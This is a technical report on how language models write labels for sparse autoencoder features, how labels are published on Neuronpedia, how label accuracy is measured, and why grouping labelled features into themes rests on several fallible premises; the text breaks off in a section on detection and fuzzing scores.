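# Automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features and their use in grouping features into themes

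## Features, labels and the argument from labels to themes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate units, called features. Ideally, a person can understand each feature on its own. For example, one might be active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another on commas. All the features of one SAE make up its dictionary. Since a dictionary has thousands or millions of features, a second language model usually writes a short description of each one, called a label. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) includes a random sample of labels for Google's Gemma 2 model, and a typical one is "references to specific tech products and their features".

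A researcher can look up a single feature's label in a public directory. To answer a broader question, such as how a chatbot's answers changed between two versions, they may group many features with similar labels, treat each group as a theme, and report the themes as findings. Getting from labels to findings takes several steps, and an error at any of them affects the result.

This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms that produce neural networks' outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Here, the parts are the features and the descriptions are their labels.

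### Tokens and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes how probable each possible next token is. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the text. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this vector, which researchers call the residual stream, as a channel that the model's components share. Each component reads from the channel, performs a computation and adds the result back. Some components, the attention heads, also read the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector at a comma can carry information about the whole sentence before it. The model's activations on a token are the numbers in this vector at a chosen layer, or the numbers that one component outputs at that layer.

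Each neuron in a model contributes one of the numbers inside a layer. Many neurons are hard to describe because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

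*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with an example small enough to check by hand. Three concepts are represented in two dimensions by arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength *t*, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers exactly the right answer. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no concept were present. The scheme therefore depends on few concepts being present at once, as do sparse autoencoders.

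### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their version has two halves. Let $x$ be the activation vector on one token and let $F$ be the number of features, which is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. The encoder computes one number for each feature $i$:

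$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation on that token, and the feature is active when the number is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from these numbers alone:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector, also learned in training. Each $d_i$ is a vector in the same space as $x$, called the feature's decoder direction. The feature adds $d_i$ to the rebuilt activation in proportion to how active it is. Two features with nearly parallel decoder directions therefore move the rebuilt activation in nearly the same direction.

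Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activations, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and the constant $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

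Other designs get sparsity differently. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep only the *k* largest activations on each token, so a researcher chooses the number of active features directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public suite for Google's Gemma 3 models, gives each feature its own threshold, sets activations below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features. The design therefore partly determines whether a weak response counts as activity.

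Neither term of the loss measures meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and they treat the recovery of any particular underlying structure as a separate question. Training produces features that have numbers but no names. For example, the strongest activations of feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones extend to similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. People named this feature "The Golden Gate Bridge" after looking at where it was active.

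Researchers use the word "feature" both for a unit of a sparse autoencoder and for a concept that the language model itself may work with. McDougall and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling the units "latents". Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they leaned towards the first view because similar features recur in different models. From here on, "feature" always means a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

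### Why a language model writes the labels

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries range from about 16,000 features to about a million. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and the three for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million.

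At one minute per feature, a person working forty hours a week would need nearly seven weeks for the smallest of these dictionaries and around 280 years for the largest. Skipping the 65% of features in the 34-million-feature dictionary that were never active over a sample of ten million tokens would still leave about a century of work. Each dictionary also covers only one place in one model, and *Gemma Scope 2* has separate dictionaries for three places in every layer, for models of five sizes.

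Few features are active at a time, but this helps only a little. On Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, so a researcher studying a single sentence could ignore nearly all of the dictionary. But different tokens can activate different features, and a sentence of twenty tokens may involve thousands. A researcher comparing two collections of documents cannot know in advance which features will differ.

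So a language model, called the explainer, writes the labels. It reads snippets of text on which a feature is active and describes what they seem to have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of its procedure at $200 per million features. At that price, it is practical to label every feature once and let others reuse the labels. For example, in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reused 61,521 existing labels for a dictionary of 65,536 features and wrote new ones only for selected features.

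### From labels to themes

Tens of thousands of labels are still too many to read, which is the main reason for grouping them. A theme is a group of features that a researcher treats as expressing one subject or behaviour.

One way to group features is by the similarity of their labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model label 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. They converted each label into a text embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar wording or meaning, and drew a map in which features with similar labels are close together. One region contains features for punctuation, and another contains features for programming terms, symbols and emojis.

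In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of about 262,000 features to study how a model's play changed while it trained on the board game Diplomacy. They selected features whose activity rose or fell during training, labelled them, and used a language model to group those with similar labels into what they call Meta-Features. One of these themes was a habit of adopting the persona of Napoleon, including royal titles. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a single prompt for both labelling and grouping. A language model receives a list of features, writes a one-sentence caption for each, and sorts them into clusters.

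In this report, a theme is always a group of features. *In your own words* (2026), which presents a method for analysing free-text survey answers, instead uses "theme" for a single feature and finds 32 per set of answers.

For example, a company might want to know how two versions of its customer-service chatbot differ. A researcher could run replies from both versions through a language model with a labelled dictionary, pick the ten features whose activity differs most, and sort their labels into three themes.

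| Theme | Labels of the features in it |
|---|---|
| Apology | expressions of regret; phrases admitting a mistake; requests for forgiveness |
| Money | prices in dollars; refunds and returned payments; bank transfers; discounts and special offers |
| Punctuation | commas before a conjunction; full stops at the end of a sentence; opening quotation marks |

Suppose at least one apology feature is active in 150 of 1,000 replies from the old version and in 400 of 1,000 from the new one. The researcher reports that the new chatbot apologises more. The researcher leaves out the punctuation theme because it looks dull.

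### The argument

The report about apologies seems to follow directly from the counts. It actually relies on five premises, which any conclusion of this kind needs in some form:

1. The label is a correct description of what the feature responds to.
2. Where the label describes punctuation or a subject, that is the level at which the feature works.
3. The label holds for text unlike the text from which the explainer's examples came.
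4. Features with similar labels are similar features.
5. A group formed in this way matches something real in the model or the text.

Conclusion: the themes found among the labels are themes of the model or the text.

The argument depends most obviously on the first premise. If the feature labelled "expressions of regret" is active on any polite phrase, then the new chatbot may only be more polite. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, which is the right way to read a label until someone has checked it against text the explainer did not see.

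The second premise concerns whether a feature is a surface feature or a content feature. A surface feature responds to particular tokens, punctuation, position or grammar, while a content feature responds to a subject or meaning across different wordings. The researcher dropped the feature labelled "full stops at the end of a sentence" as a surface feature. If that feature is active only on full stops that end an apology, the label is true of every example, but the feature still belongs in the first row of the table. The opposite mistake can also happen, when a feature whose label names a subject responds to only one word.

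The third premise involves two bodies of text. The labelling corpus supplies the examples for the explainer, and the study corpus is the text that the researcher analyses, here the chatbot's replies. A feature that is active on discounts and special offers in a labelling corpus of web pages might be active on any cheerful sentence in customer-service chat.

The argument needs the fourth premise because the researcher sorted descriptions, while the conclusion is about features. The labels "expressions of regret" and "phrases admitting a mistake" are close in meaning, but that does not show whether the two features are active on the same replies or have similar decoder directions.

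The fifth premise concerns the group as a whole. Even if all ten labels are accurate, the sorting could still be arbitrary. Refunds might be grouped with apologies, for example, because a company often offers both at once. What would make a theme real also depends on whether the conclusion is about a text or about a model, and the two differ more often than one might expect. Yan and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy but used features of a different model, Gemma 3, to read the transcripts. Jiang and colleagues use this approach more generally and call the model that supplies the features the "reader". A theme found this way is primarily a theme of the text. For such a theme to be real, it may be enough that the replies in the apology group do apologise.

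Calling something a theme of the model is a larger claim. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that the activations carry some information about the feature. A higher level is that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour by the expected route. The highest is an account that correctly predicts the model's behaviour in cases that weren't used to build it. "Apology is a theme of the model" could mean any of these, and each needs different evidence.

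## How labels are generated and published

The usual method of writing labels was applied to neurons before it was applied to sparse autoencoder features. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 as the explainer to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an earlier OpenAI model, from text on which each neuron was strongly active. Most of these labels scored badly when a language model used them to predict the neurons' activations. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

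Researchers soon applied the same procedure to features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source version. Paulo and colleagues then tested a later version in detail. This section describes their version because they published their prompts and measured the effect of most of their choices.

### From a corpus to a label

The procedure starts by running a corpus through the model and recording where each feature is active and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, split into passages of 256 tokens. A feature that is never active has no examples, so it cannot get a label this way. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer were never active, and another 15% were active no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length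 used to train the dictionary, only 5% of features were never active.

The next step is to choose examples for each feature. The simplest method is to take the examples that activate the feature most strongly. The alternative is to sample from the whole range of activations, either at random or by taking equal numbers from each tenth of the range. Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 examples per feature.

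Each example here is a 32-token window of text. The windows have to be short because the explainer receives many of them at once, but a short window can leave out the cause of an activation. If a feature is active on full stops that end a long apology, the explainer may be given only the last few words before the full stop. Paulo and colleagues expected their procedure to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text, and left those for later work.

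The explainer's prompt also has to show which tokens in the window were active. Bills and colleagues listed the tokens one per line, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. EleutherAI kept the sentence whole and put double angle brackets around the active tokens, which is closer to how a person would read it. Paulo and colleagues kept the brackets and listed each active token's activation strength after the example.

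The explainer's prompt contains instructions to describe the patterns that the examples share, keep the description short, and never mention the brackets, along with a few solved cases. In one case, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the correct answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

Other instructions limit what a label can express. The explainer may ignore uninformative examples. It must not list several possible interpretations, so a feature with two unrelated uses gets a single description that covers both or leaves one out. Its reply must end with a label, so even a feature with no visible pattern gets one. The program stores only the last line of the reply.

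### Which examples and which explainer

Paulo and colleagues tested these choices on more than 500 features. They scored each label by how well another language model could use it to pick out the passages on which the feature was active (detection) or the examples with correctly marked tokens (fuzzing). Guessing would score about 0.5 on either test. The table gives the median scores.

| Choice | Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
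|---|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| | Random from the whole range | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Number of examples | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
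| | A person (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Comparison | Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The medians differ little, but the source of the examples can greatly change an individual label. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is active on the word "buffer". Given only the feature's strongest examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, as something that separates or protects. Given examples from across the whole range, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, although a buffer and Buffy have little in common except their spelling. The second label scored 0.95 on fuzzing, against 0.80 for the first, because the feature was active on all of these words.

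For another feature, the strongest examples produced the better label. They were about food, often leftovers, and the explainer's label scored 0.89 on both tests. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. Neither way of sampling is therefore reliable for every feature. The strongest examples tend to produce clear labels that are too narrow, while a wider sample can produce a label too broad to be useful.

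Other choices mattered less. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made labelling much slower without clearly improving the labels, and moderate changes to window length had little effect. The two larger models and the human labeller scored similarly, which suggests that a better explainer would not have helped much with the same examples, at least on these tests.

Writing a label is also much cheaper than checking it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling costs $200 per million features, or about $20 for 100,000. Testing those 100,000 labels by detection with Llama 3.1 70B, on 100 passages each, would cost about $588, nearly thirty times as much. This difference may be one reason many public labels have no score.

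### Neuronpedia

Paulo and colleagues released their labels together with Neuronpedia, the main public directory of features. Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million features and other vectors. Users can search by meaning, which compares the query with the text of the labels and so works only as well as the labels do, or enter a passage to see which features are most active on it. Each feature has a page with its label, its top-activating examples, the share of tokens on which it is active and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Users can also try the feature on their own text.

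Neuronpedia names each labelling method. Its *oai_token-act-pair* method adapts OpenAI's 2023 method and was the site's main one for a long time. A May 2025 version, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also gives the explainer the output tokens that the feature promotes most, along with instructions to write shorter labels without stock openings such as "phrases related to". These openings can affect how labels are grouped by similarity, because they make labels for unrelated features look more alike.

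The site's newer methods give the explainer less text. *np_max-act-logits* attempts to reproduce a method that Anthropic used. The explainer receives 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token, and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. *np_max-act* is a simpler version without the output tokens. *np_acts-logits-general* provides the same evidence as *np_max-act-logits* but gives fewer instructions, and Neuronpedia recommends it for stronger explainers.

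The default explainer has varied too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) names Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the default for Gemma 3 features in May 2026. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-4o mini as the source of the default labels it used for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Both are small, cheap models. Users can also request a new label from a different explainer, so one page may have several labels.

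The same neuron or feature can have conflicting labels. For the first neuron in GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has a label from GPT-4 Turbo about names of people and places, and one that GPT-5 wrote with the same method about one particular basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score. A neuron may well respond to several unrelated things, but features can have conflicting labels too. One feature has the label "phrases related to types or categories" and another about "tools and features available in online platforms". A researcher sorting features into themes might put it under classification or under technology, depending on which label they downloaded.

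Labels can also change after publication. Karne, who studied whether labels hold across languages, found that Neuronpedia attaches no version number or date to a label. Karne therefore downloaded every label within two days and published the copies with the study. Without such a copy, a researcher who later looks up the same features may find different labels and be unable to tell when they changed.

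Neuronpedia acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 200 features drawn at random from one dictionary of about 262,000 features for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top-activating examples were too varied to show a clear pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

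This result is much worse than one would expect from the scores in the table, although the two are hard to compare. Meng and colleagues studied a different dictionary and required a coherent pattern, whereas a label can score well above chance by being partly right. They also found that good labels were more common among low-numbered features, which training prioritises in that dictionary. A researcher who browses only the first few hundred features may therefore overestimate the quality of the labels.

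### One feature page

Feature 26,267 in a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, is labelled "groups of punctuation marks like commas and periods". Its Neuronpedia page lists the labelling method as *oai_token-act-pair* and the explainer as GPT-4o mini. An account called "bot" requested the label, presumably as part of a large batch.

The page's text sample consists of 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens, from a version of the Pile, a large public text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. The feature is active on 0.016% of tokens, which would be about 670 tokens in a sample of that size. This is very rare for a feature that supposedly responds to commas and full stops, since ordinary English has one every few words. The word "groups" in the label may explain the difference, if the feature is active only where several marks occur together.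 The feature may also respond to punctuation only in a particular kind of text. The label isn't enough to determine whether either explanation is correct, and the page shows only the words "No Scores" under it.

The page also lists the output tokens that the feature affects most. The feature mostly promotes symbols for single bytes, which the model uses to spell out characters that have no token of their own. It mostly suppresses clusters of punctuation and markup, such as a closing bracket followed by a question mark. Neither list contains an ordinary comma or full stop. This is weak evidence against the label, because the feature is in the model's first layer and the lists leave out its effects through all the later layers. The explainer did not have the lists when it wrote the label, since this labelling method uses only the activations.

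Another feature of the same model, two layers later, is labeled "punctuation marks and their associated usage in sentences". Neuronpedia used the same method, explainer and text sample for it. This feature is active on 0.995% of tokens, about sixty times as often as the first. Someone who read only the labels would probably put both features in the same theme and would not expect this difference in frequency.

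Labels for other dictionaries can be based on a different corpus. For a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages from SlimPajama, another large text collection. Labels from different dictionaries therefore often come from different texts too, which affects comparisons between them.

### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

Everything so far describes the text on which a feature is active. A feature also affects what the model writes next, which can be quite different. In EleutherAI's example from a Pythia model, the explainer, Llama 3 70B, first described a feature as active on function words and punctuation marks, with no common pattern in the text before them. It then added female pronouns to the description because the feature promoted "her", "she" and "herself".

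Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to write labels from this kind of evidence. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ and computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens that the feature promotes most have the highest scores in $w$, and those it suppresses most have the lowest. The explainer reads the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a label. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random passages, sets the feature to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. TokenChange takes more computation, but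 it includes the feature's effects through later layers.

Two tests compared these labels with ordinary ones. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. In the output test, a language model read three sets of text from the model being studied, each produced with a different feature turned up, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

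Ordinary labels did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels based on all the evidence usually did best on both. For example, one feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promoted words about war. Together these suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither kind of label would have described on its own.

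Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 features of Gemma 2 and judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the other, in another 23% the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation. The sample included only features whose labels had passed both tests, so agreement across a whole dictionary may be lower.

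Output-based labels can also cover features that are never active in the labelling corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. However, output-based labelling works less well in early layers, and it cannot easily describe a feature that depends on something other than words, such as a token's position in the text.

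Input-based labels are the relevant ones for grouping features into the themes of a text. A claim about the model's themes also needs evidence of which outputs the features promote.

### Several labels, or labels that survive a test

The feature for "buffer" and "Buffy" would be easier to describe with two labels. PRISM, a method that Kopf and colleagues published in 2025, gives a feature several descriptions when it responds to several things, as Karne explains. This makes it easier to see that a feature is mixed, but it complicates grouping, because a feature with three descriptions may belong in three themes.

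Another improvement is to write several candidate labels and keep the best. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, choosing the candidate that best predicted the neuron's activations. Of these labels, 89.8% passed the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, compared with 85.6% of labels from a single attempt. They still did worse on the output test than labels based on output tokens, because choosing among descriptions of the input cannot add information about the output.

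Agents take this further by running experiments. In SAGE (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Meng and colleagues cite as an example, the agent proposes an explanation, tests it against the feature's activations, and revises it. This addresses a weakness of the standard procedure, which shows the explainer only preselected examples. To test whether a feature responds to full stops after apologies, for example, an agent can write an apology and an ordinary sentence and compare the activations. This takes more work per feature, which matters for a dictionary of a million features.

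### Trained explainers

Two projects from 2026 trained language models to write labels from a feature's direction, without any example text. In *SAEVerbalizer*, a program adds the decoder direction to a language model's activations while the model reads a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:", and the model's continuation is the label. Meng and colleagues trained the later layers of Gemma 3 models on this task, using up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia. After their discouraging check of 200 labels, they used another language model before training to filter out features with inconsistent examples or vague labels.

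They then tested the models on features not used in training. For the largest model and an early layer, the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set, compared with less than 3% before training. For a late layer, agreement was 25% to 52%. The test covered only features that had passed the filter, and it was fairly lenient, since the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the original. It also measured agreement with labels that a language model had written from top-activating examples, and those labels may be wrong.

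In some cases where the labels disagree, the new method's label is better. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model labelled it "forever". The feature activated most strongly on the word "forever" in every example, so Neuronpedia's label, which describes a general idea, was too broad.

*SAEExplainer* also starts by training a language model, the explainer, on Neuronpedia's labels, but then uses feature activations to improve on them. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a feature, and another language model writes short texts to match each one. The researchers run these texts through the original model and record the feature's highest activation. They then train the explainer to prefer labels whose texts activated the feature strongly, and repeat the process once.

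He et al. measured how often texts written from a feature's label activated that feature. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 46% for labels from *SAEExplainer* and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels. Labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, also on Neuronpedia, reached 40% and 39%, so stronger explainers without special training achieved most of the improvement over the default labels. Paulo et al. had earlier found little benefit from using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 3.1 70B, but both results may be right because the default labels came from a weaker model and the tests differed.

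The remaining advantage of *SAEExplainer* calls for some caution because its training rewarded almost the same thing this test measures. A label can score well by naming a few words that reliably activate the feature, even if it misses the feature's other uses. For one feature, Neuronpedia's default label described web development and programming in general, and a text based on it produced no activation. The *SAEExplainer* label named the Dart programming language and quoted specific file names, which then appeared in the test text and activated the feature strongly. That label is clearly more useful, but the result does not show whether it covers everything the feature responds to. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is a more independent check because the training did not reward it directly, and *SAEExplainer* scored best on it in five of six comparisons.

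Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. As Karne describes them, they translate a whole activation vector into a written explanation. Each explanation covers everything the method can read from the model's activity on one token, whereas a feature's label covers one part of that activity across all tokens. Researchers could use these explanations to help check a label, for instance by comparing it with the explanations for tokens where the feature is active. But the explanations do not replace labels when a researcher counts how often the same feature is active in two sets of documents.

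## What it means for a label to be accurate

Inferring themes from labels assumes that each label correctly describes what its feature responds to. But a label can be correct in one way and wrong in another, and each of the usual scores measures only some of these kinds of correctness. For example, someone who calls a feature's label "expressions of regret" accurate could mean any of five things.

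### Five things "accurate" can mean

A label's fit with the feature's strongest examples is the easiest kind of accuracy to check. Anyone who reads the first few snippets on a feature's page is checking this. But the weaker activations may look quite different. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds strongly to the word "each" and also to many unrelated, general words, so a label about "each" would fit the strongest examples and miss much of the rest.

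A label that describes a feature's weak activations as well as its strong ones may still be too broad to predict when the feature will be active. Another feature in *FADE* responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years' experience under one's belt, but its label is just "belt". The label fits the activating text well enough, since the word is always there, but when a language model writes sentences from that label, most of them don't activate the feature.

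That failure concerns another property, sensitivity, which means that text matching the label should activate the feature. The difficulty of this test depends on who writes the text. If a language model is asked to write examples for the label "expressions of regret", it will probably produce several versions of "I'm so sorry", and a feature that responds only to the word "sorry" would pass. Ordinary text also contains sentences such as "I should never have sold that house", which fit the label equally well but would not activate the feature.

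A label's precision is the share of all text fitting the label that activates the feature. Even perfect precision would not show how the feature affects the model's output. A feature could be active on every mention of a year and on nothing else, and the model might still complete "The year after 2003 is" without using it. A label is accurate about the feature's effect if it predicts how the output changes when someone changes the feature.

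*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six pictures to show how a label can be too broad or too narrow. In the example, a neuron is active on the three pictures of pets (a dog, a cat and another dog) and inactive on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the neuron, so its recall is 1, but it also fits the other three, so its precision is only 0.5. The label "dog" has a precision of 1 but misses the cat, which lowers its recall to 0.67. Of the three labels, only "pet" scores 1 on both measures.

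Recall and precision here measure how well the label predicts the feature's activity. Some papers instead measure how well the feature detects the label's subject, which swaps the meanings of the two terms.

### A high score for a label that is far too broad

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 short windows of text, and a feature is active on 1,000 of them. Its label, "expressions of regret", fits 20,000 windows, including 900 of the active ones. Many scores are a form of balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active windows that fit the label and the share of inactive windows that do not.

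$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{900}{1{,}000} + \frac{979{,}900}{999{,}000}\right) \approx \frac{0.900 + 0.981}{2} \approx 0.94$$

The score is high even though the feature is active on only 900 of the 20,000 windows that fit the label, or 4.5%. The other 19,100 hardly affect the score because they make up less than 2% of the inactive windows.

The table compares this label with a narrower one and a broader one that fit the same 900 active windows. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

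| Windows that fit the label | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.94 | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| 40,000 | 0.93 | 2.25% | 0.04 |

A small test set makes the problem harder to notice. With 100 active and 100 inactive windows drawn at random, about 90 of the active ones and two of the inactive ones would fit the label. Precision in this sample would be 90 out of 92, or 98%, but the sample has equal numbers of active and inactive windows, whereas the corpus has 999 inactive windows for every active one.

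When the feature is active, the label is right nine times out of ten, so the feature is a good way to find some examples of regret. It is a bad way to measure how much regret a text contains, because it is inactive on 95.5% of the windows that express regret. Perhaps it responds only to "I deeply regret" and a few similar phrases. If a new chatbot used those phrases more often but apologised less in every other way, the feature's activity would rise while the amount of regret fell. A researcher who assumed the label covered every expression of regret would then wrongly report that regret had increased.

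### Simulation

OpenAI scored its 2023 neuron labels by simulation. The scorer reads a label and some snippets, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$ over $n$ tokens:

$$\rho = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_s}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations. Simulation therefore tests whether a label predicts the strength of an activation as well as its presence. Paulo and colleagues point out that simulating sparse autoencoder features is mostly a matter of finding the active tokens, because these features are inactive on nearly all tokens.

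Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on few snippets. OpenAI used ten per neuron, five of those that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. A label can score well on these ten by fitting the strongest examples. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. But if one snippet in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random snippets does is about 0.5%, and if none does, the label can get a perfect score.

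To find out how often high-scoring labels were wrong, Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted with label scores of at least 0.8. (Feldhus and Kopf report about 1,000 such neurons.) For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it.

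On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels contained some information. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a mention of Wednesday, inactive on a mention of Thursday, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. All 300 labels had high simulation scores, which left little variation to correlate, so a weak correlation is not very surprising. Still, a simulation score above 0.8 did not guarantee a high F1.

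These results may not carry over to features, because they are for neurons in an old model and the test counted any activation above zero, however weak. Huang and colleagues also ran an early test of grouping. They took the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to a given label and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of their activations, to predict what the label covered. F1 rose to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. The similarity of the labels therefore contributed little to the improvement, most of which came from using more neurons and a trained probe.

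### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Detection and fuzzing, which Paulo and colleagues used to compare ways of labelling, treat a label as a yes-or-no prediction. The scorer judges whole snippets in detection and marked tokens in fuzzing. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets per feature, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating snippets judged correctly}}{\text{all activating snippets}} + \frac{\text{other snippets judged correctly}}{\text{all other snippets}}\right)$$

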